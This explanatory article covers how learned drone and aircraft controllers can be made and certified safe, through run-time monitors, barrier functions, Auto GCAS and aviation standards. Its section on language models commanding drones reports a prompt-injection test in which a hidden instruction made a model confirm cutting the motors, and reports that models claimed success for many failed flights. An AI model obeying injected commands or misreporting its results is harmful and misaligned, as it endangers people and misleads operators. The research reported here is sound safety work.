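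An approaching aeroplane grows most in the image during the last few seconds, when the growth is least useful. Each time the distance halves, the aeroplane covers four times as many pixels, but the time left halves as well. Movement doesn't help much either, because two aircraft flying straight at constant speed towards a collision each stay at the same point in the other's view. Aircraft that will miss drift across the image, which makes them easier to pick out from the background.

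The racing results show how much resolution matters. MonoRace's camera takes images of 820 by 616 pixels, but its gate-finding network accepts only 384 by 384. Shrinking the whole image to fit made distant gates too small to detect. Bahnam and colleagues detected 36% more gate corners by cropping the image to the area where the next gates should be, and keeping that area at full resolution when the gates were far away. This was possible because the drone carries a map of the track. A drone can't carry a map of the intruders it will meet, so it has to search the whole image, which in the 12-megapixel example has about 80 times as many pixels as the racing network accepts.

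False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a false alarm in one image out of 10,000 would mean three or four false alarms every hour. Raising the threshold for an alarm removes many of them, but it also makes the detector miss faint, distant aircraft, which the drone most needs to notice early. Designers can require a detection in several images in a row, but this delays the alarm and doesn't remove false alarms that persist, such as those caused by dirt on the lens.

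### Misses that come in runs

Images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so an aircraft that is hard to see against a dark hillside in one image will still be hard to see in the next. This makes a long run of misses more likely than it would be if the misses were independent. With independent misses, a detector that missed an aircraft in 10% of images would miss it in ten images in a row only once in 10 billion tries.

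Let $p$ be the probability of a miss in each image, and suppose that it differs from one encounter to another. The probability of missing all $n$ images is then the average of $p^n$ over encounters, which is never smaller than the average of $p$ raised to the power $n$:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ missed}) = E[p^n] \ge (E[p])^n.$$

Suppose that $p$ is 2% in nine encounters out of ten and 82% in the tenth, where the background is difficult. The average is still 10%, but the chance of missing ten images in a row is about 1.4%, more than 100 million times higher than if the misses were independent. Nearly all of that chance comes from the difficult encounters. Even a carefully measured miss rate per image is therefore not enough to work out how often a drone fails to detect an aircraft at all.

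MonoRace had a fault of this kind. Its long camera cables bent under high thrust and touched other electronics, which corrupted images mostly during the hardest acceleration, when the drone most needed clear images. In ten recorded flights, between 8% and 75% of the images were corrupted. The drone could complete two laps with half of its images corrupted, because the software rejected bad measurements and relied on the occasional good one. In the flight with 75% corrupted, it flew more than 25 m without a usable image, got through one gate and hit the next.

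### What an 88.4% guarantee means

Statistical theory can guarantee a drone's success rate on new obstacles, provided they resemble the ones it trained on. In 2020 a group at Princeton University trained a small drone on a thousand simulated obstacle courses, then flew it down a 60-foot corridor of cardboard cylinders, as Princeton Engineering's *Machine learning guarantees robots’ performance in unknown territory* reports. The theory guaranteed a success rate of 88.4% on new courses, and the drone avoided the obstacles in 18 of 20 trials.

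Such guarantees rest on generalisation theory, which limits how much worse a trained system can do on new cases than on those already seen. The simplest version applies to a controller that is fixed before testing. If it flies $N$ courses drawn at random, then with 95% confidence its true failure rate is at most

$$\text{observed failure rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}}.$$

For 1,000 courses, the second term is 3.9 percentage points, and halving it requires four times as many courses. If there are no failures, the rule of three gives a tighter limit.

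The guarantee also holds only if the new courses come from the same source as the old ones. Avoiding cylinders in a corridor doesn't show that a drone can avoid power lines or glass. The 20 real trials are a weak check, since 18 successes show only that the true success rate is probably above about 72%. Anirudha Majumdar, who led the work, said the group's guarantees ranged from about 80% to 95% depending on the task, and that 95% probably wasn't good enough for a drone in a real environment.

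Set beside the figures from crewed aviation, these rates look like this:

| System | Failures | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Swift | 32% lost to a collision | 25 races |
| MonoRace, M23 | 11.6% | 43 flights |
| MonoRace, M17 | 29% | 7 flights |
| Princeton drone | 11.6% at most, by the guarantee | New courses of the same kind |
| TCAS 7.1, intruder without TCAS | Risk ratio of 12.3% | Simulated encounters |
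| Learned runway detector for a cargo aircraft | 0.01% allowed | Approaches |
| Catastrophic failure condition | $10^{-9}$ allowed | Per flight hour |

The Princeton drone's obstacle avoidance fails about as often as TCAS when it is needed, but it is needed far more often. An airliner needs TCAS only when the other layers have failed. In the US data, an aircraft without TCAS would have a near mid-air collision (NMAC) about once in 20,000 flight hours, so a TCAS that failed in 11.6% of those cases would allow one NMAC in roughly 170,000 hours. The Princeton drone meets obstacles on every flight, so the same failure rate would allow a crash about every nine flights.

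M23's 43 flights lasted about a quarter of an hour in total, so its five failures amount to roughly 18 per flight hour. That is more than 10 billion times the rate allowed for airliners. It would be unfair to hold a racing drone to that standard, but faster laps would not bring it any closer. In *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, Schopferer, Donkels and colleagues point out that aviation's risk analysis relies on failure rates, and they list how to assess those rates for learned components as an open question.

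### The Amazon test crashes

A drone can also crash because its controller responds correctly to a false measurement. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other during test flights in Oregon. Their propellers stopped about 200 ft above the ground because, according to DroneDJ (2025), the drones had wrongly registered a landing.

The official probable cause was a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to the loss of power, according to the copy of the accident record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ, citing Bloomberg, reports that the update had made the lidar, a laser range finder, more sensitive, and that rain then produced false readings. But the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.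 The role of rain is therefore disputed, although the false altitude is well established.

A second sensor might have prevented the crashes. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that the company had removed the squat switches, which detect when a drone is on the ground. The MK30 drops its parcels from about 13 ft, so unlike the previous model, it doesn't need to land in customers' gardens. The FAA approved Amazon's changes in March 2025. DroneXL (2025) reports Amazon's statement that it had used several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could no longer cause an accident.

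The official cause doesn't mention machine learning. The OECD's computer-written entry, *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), attributes the incident to an "AI malfunction", but nothing in the official finding supports that. Stopping the motors after landing is a sensible rule, and it would have been possible to prove that the software always obeys it. A learned controller is just as vulnerable to bad sensor data. MonoRace's control network relies on a perfect position estimate, and the drone crashed when its accelerometer caused a bad one.

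The two drones also failed in the same way within minutes of each other, as can be expected when drones run the same software. *Flying* reports that two more Amazon drones hit the same obstacle minutes apart in October 2025.

Test teams can deliberately create unusual combinations of hazards. In February 2025, Amazon employees placed a cart under a hovering MK30 and flew another drone above it to test how the MK30 would choose a safe landing. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) classifies the result as a collision and records substantial damage to the MK30.

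### Language models in command

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have begun to direct drones. A person types a request, the model issues commands such as "take off" or "fly to this point" every few seconds, and a conventional autopilot carries them out and stabilises the aircraft. The right answer is even less well defined than in racing, because it depends on what the person meant.

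Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, tested eleven models in 1,010 simulated flights and judged each flight from the aircraft's own records. On one common autopilot, eight models passed at least 90% of six routine missions. When the first mission also had to include a hover of the right length, only one model did. The models have no clock, and when asked to hold for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials. In tests with real drones in netted cages, models from five companies all flew a mission that was new to them, though some needed more than one attempt.

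The models were also easy to mislead. The researchers hid an instruction to cut the motors in a model's input, and had the software ask the model for confirmation before cutting them. The model confirmed, and the simulated drone's motors stopped. Limits that the model couldn't override worked better. In 62 trials, a model commanded the drone to leave its permitted area, and separate software blocked the command every time.

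The models reported half of the 124 failed flights to the operator as successes. Of these 62 false reports, 28 can be traced to a message from the researchers' own software, usually one in which "success" meant only that the autopilot had accepted a command. The other 34 were the models' own mistakes.

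## How can a controller that cannot be proved correct be flown safely?

An unproved controller can fly safely if a simpler, trusted system monitors it and takes over before the controller causes harm. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and it requires them to prove only that the simpler system works, which may be possible even when the controller is a large neural network. Unlike a safety net, which corrects a network's known errors, run-time assurance needs no list of correct answers, but it does need a reliable way to detect approaching danger and a manoeuvre that always escapes it.

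### A monitor, a backup and a rule for switching

A controller that cannot be proved correct can be paired with a trusted backup. The untrusted controller normally flies the aircraft, while a monitor checks the aircraft's state and the controller's commands. A switching rule determines when the backup takes over, and the backup can carry out one simple manoeuvre, such as stopping and hovering. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to the Simplex architecture, which co-author Lui Sha described in 2001.

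The monitor doesn't depend on how the primary controller works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) that the safety proof therefore gets no harder when the controller grows, and engineers needn't repeat it after retraining a network. They also warn that engineers using run-time assurance still need some confidence in the primary controller.

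The switching rule is the difficult part, because an aircraft can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but which no driver could stop in time. They call a state safe only if the vehicle can stay within its limits from then on, given how hard it can brake and turn.

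Suppose a drone is flying at 10 m/s towards a wall. It can brake at 5 m/s², and its brakes take effect 0.2 seconds after the monitor triggers the backup. The distance it needs is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 \times 0.2 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 2 + 10 = 12 \text{ m}.$$

The backup must take over at least 12 m from the wall. At 20 m/s, the distance rises to 44 m.

This calculation is accurate only if its inputs are. If the drone can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 14.5 m to stop, and a backup that starts at 12 m hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. If the learned controller is still accelerating at 5 m/s² during the delay, the drone needs 14.2 m. A monitor that checks ten times a second may also react up to a metre late. Designers add margins for these errors, but each margin makes the backup interrupt more flights that would have ended safely without it.

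Most aircraft lack such a short formula. For these, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state at every check, and trigger the manoeuvre when the simulated path is about to break a limit.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter jets provide the best evidence that this works in service. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the F-16's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

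Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft. The instructor called for a recovery three times over the radio. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither tally is dated, and the lower one is probably just older. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, which accounts for three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The 98% figure can't come from the saves alone, because even 12 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure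 rate of 22%, and a list of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

Needless recoveries also matter, because a sudden 5 g pull can ruin a mission or endanger a nearby aircraft. The developers put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third, so the system waits until the last moment to act. One test programme made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Edwards Air Force Base reports that engineers have since adjusted the path predictions and altitude margins to protect pilots in more situations with fewer nuisance activations. These accounts give no nuisance rate, so it is hard to tell how many flights the system has interrupted needlessly for the crashes it has prevented.

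Air forces evidently think the tradeoff is worthwhile. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy plans to add it to two more types of jet, as Aviation Week reports. Israel's air force will soon install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

In all these aircraft, the primary controller is a human pilot and the hazard is the ground, which doesn't move. Auto GCAS therefore shows that a monitor and a backup can work in service, but not how they would perform with a neural network in busy airspace. A network trained for speed might fly close to the limits all the time and need the backup more often than a pilot, who rarely does.

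### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching to a backup abandons whatever the primary controller was doing. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. Designers choose a function $h(x)$ of the aircraft's state $x$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then picks the command $u$ closest to the learned controller's command $u_{\text{learned}}$, subject to a limit on how fast $h$ may fall:

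$$\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{\text{learned}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from danger, $h$ is large and is allowed to fall quickly, so most commands pass unchanged. The allowed rate of decrease shrinks as $h$ does and reaches zero at $h = 0$. An aircraft that starts in a safe state and always obeys the condition therefore stays safe.

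Suppose a drone must stay at least 2 m from a wall and can change speed instantly. At a distance $d$ from the wall, $h = d - 2$, and $h$ falls at the drone's speed toward the wall, $v$. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the condition becomes $v \le 2(d-2)$. The filter therefore allows up to 10 m/s at 7 m, 4 m/s at 4 m and 0 m/s at 2 m. If the network outputs 8 m/s, the drone flies at 8 m/s when it is 7 m from the wall but is limited to 4 m/s at 4 m.

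A real drone can't change speed instantly. At 10 m/s and 7 m from the wall, the drone with 5 m/s² of braking would need 10 m to stop, so it would hit the wall at about 5.5 m/s. The filter would be asking for a command that the motors can't deliver. One remedy is to include the braking distance, $h = d - 2 - v^2/10$. Under full braking, the braking distance then shrinks exactly as fast as the gap, so $h$ stays constant and the drone always has a permitted command. (This version ignores the 0.2-second delay, which would need a further margin.)

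Finding a valid $h$ was easy here because the drone moves along a line. An aircraft also has roll, pitch, heading and limits on how quickly each can change. In principle, engineers can compute the largest safe set by solving an equation over all states, but the computation grows so fast with the number of variables that it soon becomes impractical.

Backup barrier functions avoid that calculation. The designer needs only a small set of states that is known to be safe, such as hovering well away from obstacles, and a backup manoeuvre that leads there. During the flight, a computer simulates the backup for the next $T$ seconds. If $x_b(\tau)$ is the simulated state after $\tau$ seconds, and $h_b$ is non-negative inside the small set, the new function is

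$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{ \min_{0 \le \tau \le T} h(x_b(\tau)),\; h_b(x_b(T)) \right\}.$$

It is non-negative if the backup would stay within the limits all the way and end in the small set. The backup is then always a permitted command, so the filter always has at least one command to choose.

The filter requires extra computation because it must also work out how the simulated path would change if the current state were slightly different (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025, *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*). For a model with $n$ variables, this means solving $n + n^2$ differential equations at every step, or 72 for an aircraft model with eight variables.

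A method that needs less computation blends the pilot's or network's command with the backup's and gives the backup more weight as $h_I$ approaches zero. It uses only the first $n$ equations. But when the two commands oppose each other, the blend can oscillate at the edge of the safe set. Van Wijk and colleagues instead calculate the smallest share of the backup command that meets the safety condition. In simulation, this removed the oscillation and required an amount of computation between those of the other two methods.

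### Barrier functions on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested the blending method on VISTA, an F-16 modified for trying out new flight software. They believe it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size aeroplane. The command was

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h_I)},$$

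where $\beta$ sets how close to a limit the backup begins to matter. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, to the left or right depending on which was shorter.

The team flew 14 test points on five flights in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break limits the team had set in open sky: a floor at 18,700 ft, a ceiling at 22,700 ft, a load between 0.2 and 4 g, and a geofence, which is a boundary drawn on the map. In one test, the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the geofence for about 25 seconds, and the aircraft kept flying parallel to it.

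Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 points, though the measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The software capped the commanded load, but the aircraft overshot the command in a way the model didn't predict. The model also left out wind and treated the aircraft as a single point. The aircraft bobbed when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the filter began to act well before the aircraft reached the floor. Giving the backup more weight could reduce the bobbing, but it would take more control away from the pilot.

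The filter enforces only the limits its designers specified. In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The researchers think limits on pitch and angle of attack might have prevented this.

Deliberately trying to break the limits is a harder test than ordinary flying, and probably resembles a faulty network more closely. Still, 14 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. None of the tests used a learned controller, and the researchers left the problem of avoiding other aircraft to future work.

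### Learning to predict a failure

A drone that flies by camera among unknown obstacles can't use these methods directly, because nobody can write down $h(x)$ for obstacles it hasn't yet detected. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained a second network as the monitor. It receives the last four depth images, which record the distance to whatever is in view, and predicts whether the drone is going to crash. If it predicts a crash, the drone stops and lands. Stopping takes about half a second, so at 20 images a second the warning has to come ten images before the crash.

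The researchers used 20,000 simulated obstacle courses, half of them to train a first version and half to refine it and calculate a guarantee. The guarantee comes from the kind of generalisation theory behind the earlier Princeton drone's 88.4%, and it limits how often the prediction is wrong on new courses of the same kind:

| | Randomly placed obstacles | Obstacles hidden behind others |
|---|---|---|
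| Crash rate without the predictor, simulated | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| Guaranteed limit on wrong predictions | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Wrong predictions, simulated | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Wrong predictions, real drone | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The predictor's three errors with the real drone were all false alarms. It caught all 11 flights that would have crashed, but 11 flights are too few to rule out a miss rate of up to 24%. The flights also didn't test the predictor against real camera errors, because a computer generated the depth images from drone and obstacle positions measured by an external motion-capture system.

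A predictor with a low overall error rate can still miss crashes, just as a network with good average accuracy can still make errors on rare turns. Farid and colleagues give a simple example in which, when at least 87.5% of flights succeed, the predictor with the fewest errors never predicts a crash. They therefore calculate separate limits for missed crashes and false alarms, and can train the predictor to treat a missed crash as more serious than a false alarm.

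A limit on how often the predictor misses a crash depends on the number of crashes in the data, so the method gets harder to apply as the controller improves. If a drone crashes on one course in 10,000, then 10,000 courses contain about one crash to learn from. A learned predictor can make a mediocre controller much safer, but it can't provide the kind of evidence that a passenger aircraft needs.

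### Can a trusted monitor use learned outputs?

Designers normally keep learned outputs out of the monitor, which can make it very cautious. Bansal and colleagues studied this in simulated self-driving cars. Their safety layer uses lidar and a geometric method that provably detects any obstacle tall enough for its distance, and it brakes to a stop if the learned system misses one. But it has no lane information, so it also brakes for a stationary obstacle in the next lane.

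Letting the safety layer use the learned system's lane markings solves much of this problem. The layer still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only eases off the throttle for one in the next lane. With an undetected obstacle in the next lane, the car completed 7 of 10 runs, up from 1, and had no collisions. With the obstacle in its own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the safety layer and stopped every time with either version of it.

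Bansal and colleagues prove that this keeps the original guarantee as long as neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector uses the other's output. That guarantee covers a failure of the learned obstacle detector alone. They also prove that the safety layer must not use anything that feeds the obstacle detector. Suppose the safety layer and the obstacle detector share an image-processing step, and that step fails. If the fault spoils the safety layer's output with probability 0.8, and the detector's error reaches the steering and brakes with probability 0.9, the car is in danger in $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$ of such failures. Without the shared step, the safety layer would have caught the detector's error.

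The condition for using lane markings doesn't rule out lane and obstacle detection failing together. In the test system, one learned model produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output feeds the other, but glare or an unfamiliar road could make both wrong at once, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case. A safety layer that uses the lane markings can then be less safe than one that ignores them. The proof also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, so it doesn't apply to an intruder aircraft.

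The same paper also tests communication in the other direction. The safety layer sends the location of a missed obstacle to the route planner, so the planner can find a new route before the brakes come on. In a separate simulation with the obstacle in the car's own lane, this let the car complete 29 of 39 runs.

### What the learned controller must still achieve

With run-time assurance, an accident needs a dangerous error by the learned controller and a failure of the protection:

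$$\text{accident rate} \approx \text{rate of dangerous errors} \times P(\text{protection fails} \mid \text{dangerous error}).$$

Suppose the monitor and backup fail once in every 100,000 times they are needed. The learned controller can then make one dangerous error every 10,000 flight hours and still meet a limit of $10^{-9}$ accidents per flight hour. That error rate is demanding, but far easier to test than one in a billion hours. A controller that makes a dangerous error every hour would exceed the limit by a factor of 10,000 with the same monitor and backup.

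The second factor is a conditional probability, and a shared fault can make it much larger. If 1% of the controller's dangerous errors come from a bad measurement that also misleads the monitor, the protection fails for at least 1% of all dangerous errors, however well its designers have proved the rest. The controller would then be allowed only one dangerous error in 10 million hours.

A monitor needs at least one measurement that doesn't come through the same sensor and software as the controller's. In the Amazon crashes in Oregon, a monitor reading the same wrong altitude would not have flagged the motor shutdown as an error. A monitor for MonoRace that used the racing drone's own position estimate would also have had the wrong position when the accelerometer hit its limit. Providing a separate measurement adds weight and cost to a small drone.

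### When the backup causes a new conflict

A backup manoeuvre that is safe near a wall may be dangerous near other aircraft. A drone that stops and hovers can't hit a building, but it may be in the path of a helicopter. A level 180-degree turn to avoid a geofence may lead back into following traffic, and pulling up to avoid the ground may cause a collision with an aircraft above. If the ownship is already following a coordinated advisory, an independent backup manoeuvre could undo the coordination that both aircraft rely on.

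The fighter programme addressed part of this by combining its system for avoiding the ground with one for avoiding other aircraft. The combined system is meant to prevent both kinds of collision (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*).

Barrier functions can also combine limits. Singletary and colleagues use the smallest of the separate $h$ values, so the aircraft counts as safe only if it meets every limit. But each added limit shrinks the set of safe states, and a single backup manoeuvre has to satisfy all of them. If the aircraft is close to the ground and beside a geofence when an intruder approaches, there may be no such manoeuvre. The monitor would have to act earlier, using a prediction of the intruder's path, which could be wrong if the intruder changes course.

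## How do authorities and standards bodies set the requirements?

Authorities base the requirements for a component on the harm its failure could cause. The worse the harm, the rarer the failure must be and the more rigorously engineers must develop the component. For ordinary software, authorities specify development tasks but no failure rate. No finished aviation standard sets equivalent tasks for learned components yet, and the regulators' guidance on them isn't binding, as Ramos Silva and Burke point out.

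### From harm to assurance level

Engineers list the ways each aircraft function could fail, either by stopping or by giving a wrong output, and put each failure in a severity class according to its worst credible effect. Each class has a probability limit and a development assurance level (DAL). The usual scheme for large aeroplanes is:

| Severity | Worst credible effect | Limit per flight hour | DAL | Objectives in DO-178C |
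|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and most people on board | $10^{-9}$ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a large loss of safety margin | $10^{-7}$ | B | 69 |
| Major | Injuries, or a significant loss of safety margin | $10^{-5}$ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | $10^{-3}$ | D | 26 |
| None | No effect on safety | None | E | 0 |

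DO-178C is the standard that regulators accept for airborne software. Its objectives are tasks, such as reviewing the requirements or testing the code against them.

A failure's class depends on the aircraft and on what else protects it. For the simplest single-engine aeroplanes, the FAA sets the limit for catastrophic failures at $10^{-6}$. If a camera warns an attentive pilot about a closed taxiway, its failures may be only minor, but they could be more serious if the camera were connected directly to the brakes.

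### Why software gets a process and no failure rate

Hardware wears out at a rate engineers can measure, but software fails only when it receives an input its developers handled wrongly, and it fails again whenever that input returns. Safety analysts therefore give a unit's hardware a share of the permitted failure probability, but give its software only an assurance level. Pai (2025) notes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and concentrate on finding and correcting development errors.

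Level A therefore means that the developers completed 71 tasks, many of them with an independent check. It doesn't mean that anyone has shown the software to fail less than once in a billion hours, which testing couldn't establish.

Most of these tasks connect requirements to code. Developers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write each as a few lines of code, and they record which lines implement which requirement. Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests ran. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also take every branch both ways. At level A they must also show that each condition in a branch can change the outcome by itself.

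TCAS, for example, suppresses its resolution advisories when the aircraft is below 900 ft and descending. A reviewer can find the line of code that does this. Three tests satisfy level A: one with the aircraft below 900 ft and descending, one with it descending but too high, and one with it below 900 ft but not descending. If the reviewer finds a line that no requirement explains, the developers must justify it or remove it.

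### Why learned weights fit badly

A public ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and the program that runs it is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU. One input is almost always enough to run every line and take both branches of the ReLU, so testing a single encounter would give full code coverage without showing whether the network gives good advice in any other.

Nobody can trace a particular weight to a specific requirement either, because training sets all the weights together to reduce an average error, and each weight affects the advisory in many situations.

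"Recognise a No Entry sign" is a clear requirement for a camera system, but no engineer can break it down into rules about pixels. The labelled images take the place of those rules, so a gap in the images is like a missing requirement. For the same reason, Pai treats the operational design domain (ODD), the declared range of conditions in which the component must work, as part of the requirements.

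The development schedules do not match either. Christensen and colleagues point out that aviation standards expect documents to be approved phase by phase, while machine learning teams train a model, look at its errors, collect more data and train again.

### From a system target to a model target

Pai argues that a learned component can have a failure probability even though it always gives the same output for the same input. The randomness comes from the environment. If $\Pr(x)$ is how often the aircraft meets input $x$, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 where the network $f$ is wrong and 0 where it is right, then

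$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x).$$

The failure probability therefore depends on the environment as well as the network. It can rise without any change to the network if the aircraft starts flying to foggier airports.

Pai's example is a camera system that warns taxiing pilots about No Entry signs. The derivation runs from the harm down to the single image:

1. The pilot is the main safeguard and should see the sign anyway, so a missing alert is a minor failure, with a limit of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour.
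2. A fault tree, which is a diagram of the component failures that can cause the failure at the top, gives missed signs a share of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation.
3. The camera must recognise a sign from 85 m away. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 66 m to stop. The other 19 m take about 1.2 seconds, and the system decides from 12 images.
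4. Software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12, so the system fails if the network misses it in 7 or more.

If $p$ is the chance of a miss in each image and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

The failure probability reaches the limit of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ at $p \approx 0.124$. Pai rounds down and allows the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images, which a fairly ordinary image classifier could achieve. At 10%, the failure probability is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a quarter of the limit.

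The result is sensitive to the miss rate and the number of detections required. An earlier study of the same system allowed a 19% miss rate and required only five detections. In Pai's formula, those values give a failure rate of about four in 10,000, twice the limit.

It is far more sensitive to independence, as a smaller example shows. Suppose a detector misses 5% of images and the software needs three detections in five. With independent misses, the system fails in

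$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2 + 5(0.05)^4(0.95) + (0.05)^5 \approx 0.12\%$$

of encounters. If the misses always coincide, so that the detector sees the object in all five images or in none, the system fails in 5% of encounters, about 43 times as many. In Pai's system, misses that always coincide would raise the failure probability to 10%, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai accepts that consecutive images aren't independent, but says that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirement and that testers must check the finished system on real image sequences. This is fair, but it means that the requirement on whole sequences provides the protection and the 10% figure is only a design guide. Testing whole sequences is feasible here because, by the rule of three, 15,000 signs without a missed alert would show a missed-alert rate below $2 \times 10^{-4}$ with 95% confidence.

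Pai also uses the kind of generalisation theory behind the Princeton drone's guarantee to calculate how many images are needed to show that the network's measured error is close to its true error. A tolerance of 0.012 with a 0.1% chance of being wrong requires 26,393 independent images, and neighbouring frames of one video don't count as independent. A tolerance of $10^{-5}$, the size of the limit for major failures, would require 38 billion.

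The example leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. It also covers only the alert to the pilot. The full system can apply the brakes itself, and that function would need its own safety analysis.

### How collision avoidance standards judge performance

Standards for collision avoidance also use statistics, but apply them to the whole system. RTCA and EUROCAE usually publish these standards jointly, including those for the ACAS X family (DO-385, DO-386 and DO-396). Katz and colleagues describe how regulators, manufacturers, airlines and the unions of pilots and controllers reach consensus on each standard. The design team regularly shows the committee its results on simulated encounters, including the risk ratio, needless alerts and reversals. Other groups often evaluate the system independently.

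The finished standard contains the decision logic, as pseudocode for TCAS and as working code in the Julia language for ACAS X, so manufacturers don't have to invent or justify it. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then issue orders telling manufacturers how to build a compliant unit, and approve its installation on each type of aircraft. Separate documents cover pilot and controller training.

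So one device is already accepted on two kinds of evidence. The committee accepts the table because of its results over many encounters, while the regulator accepts the software that reads the table because of how the manufacturer developed it. The table also set a precedent, since no person wrote its individual decisions. Katz and colleagues see the move from TCAS's rules to an optimised table as a significant step towards regulatory acceptance of more complex systems.

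A neural network could enter this process in two ways. A manufacturer could try to show that the network gives the same advisories as the standard table, which is the aim of the safety nets. Or a committee could write a new standard around the network and judge it on simulated encounters, as it judged the table. The second route would accept small differences from the table if the collision and alert rates were good enough. It would also miss errors in situations the encounter model leaves out, and a network's clustered errors could fall in those situations.

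A network for ACAS Xu would have to cover much more than the research versions do. According to Christensen and colleagues, the ACAS Xu standard, DO-386, covers aircraft speeds from 0 to 600 knots and head-on intruders from about 85,000 ft away. HCAS, the simplified version, uses a single speed of about 118 knots and covers distances only up to 56,000 ft.

### Targets for small drones

Small drones have looser targets, partly because they usually fly in emptier airspace. SORA, a risk assessment method written by an international group of aviation authorities and used in Europe to approve drone operations, sets the permitted risk ratio by how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft. The limit is 0.66 where that likelihood is low, 0.33 where it is medium and 0.1 where it is high. F3442, a detect-and-avoid specification from the standards organisation ASTM, sets the limit at 0.18 for intruders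 that broadcast their position and 0.30 for those that don't. It also limits how often the drone may come uncomfortably close without an NMAC, to 0.40 of the rate without the system for intruders that broadcast their position and 0.50 for those that don't.

TCAS version 7.1, with its risk ratio of 0.123 against an intruder without TCAS, would have narrowly missed SORA's strictest limit.

A risk ratio of 0.30 requires only modest reliability from a learned detector. If the avoidance manoeuvre works in 90% of the encounters in which the drone detects the intruder in time, the detector has to find at least 78% of intruders in time. This follows from $1 - 0.9d \le 0.30$, where $d$ is the share it finds. Testers could check that with a few hundred varied encounters.

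In the United States, the FAA's Part 108, as proposed in August 2025, would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards accepted by the FAA, instead of obtaining the type certificate that an airliner needs. Standards such as F3442 would then matter more than they do under case-by-case approval.

Another ASTM standard, F3269, covers run-time assurance. Ramos Silva and Burke explain that a formal safety assessment determines the assurance level of the monitor, and that the monitor must hand control to a recovery function. Their software for drones commanded by language models does not meet these requirements, because it mostly just refuses dangerous commands instead of handing over control, and they have not developed it to an assurance level.

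### EASA's learning assurance

EASA has published the most detailed guidance on learned components. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) is 283 pages long and covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work in a team with them (Level 2).

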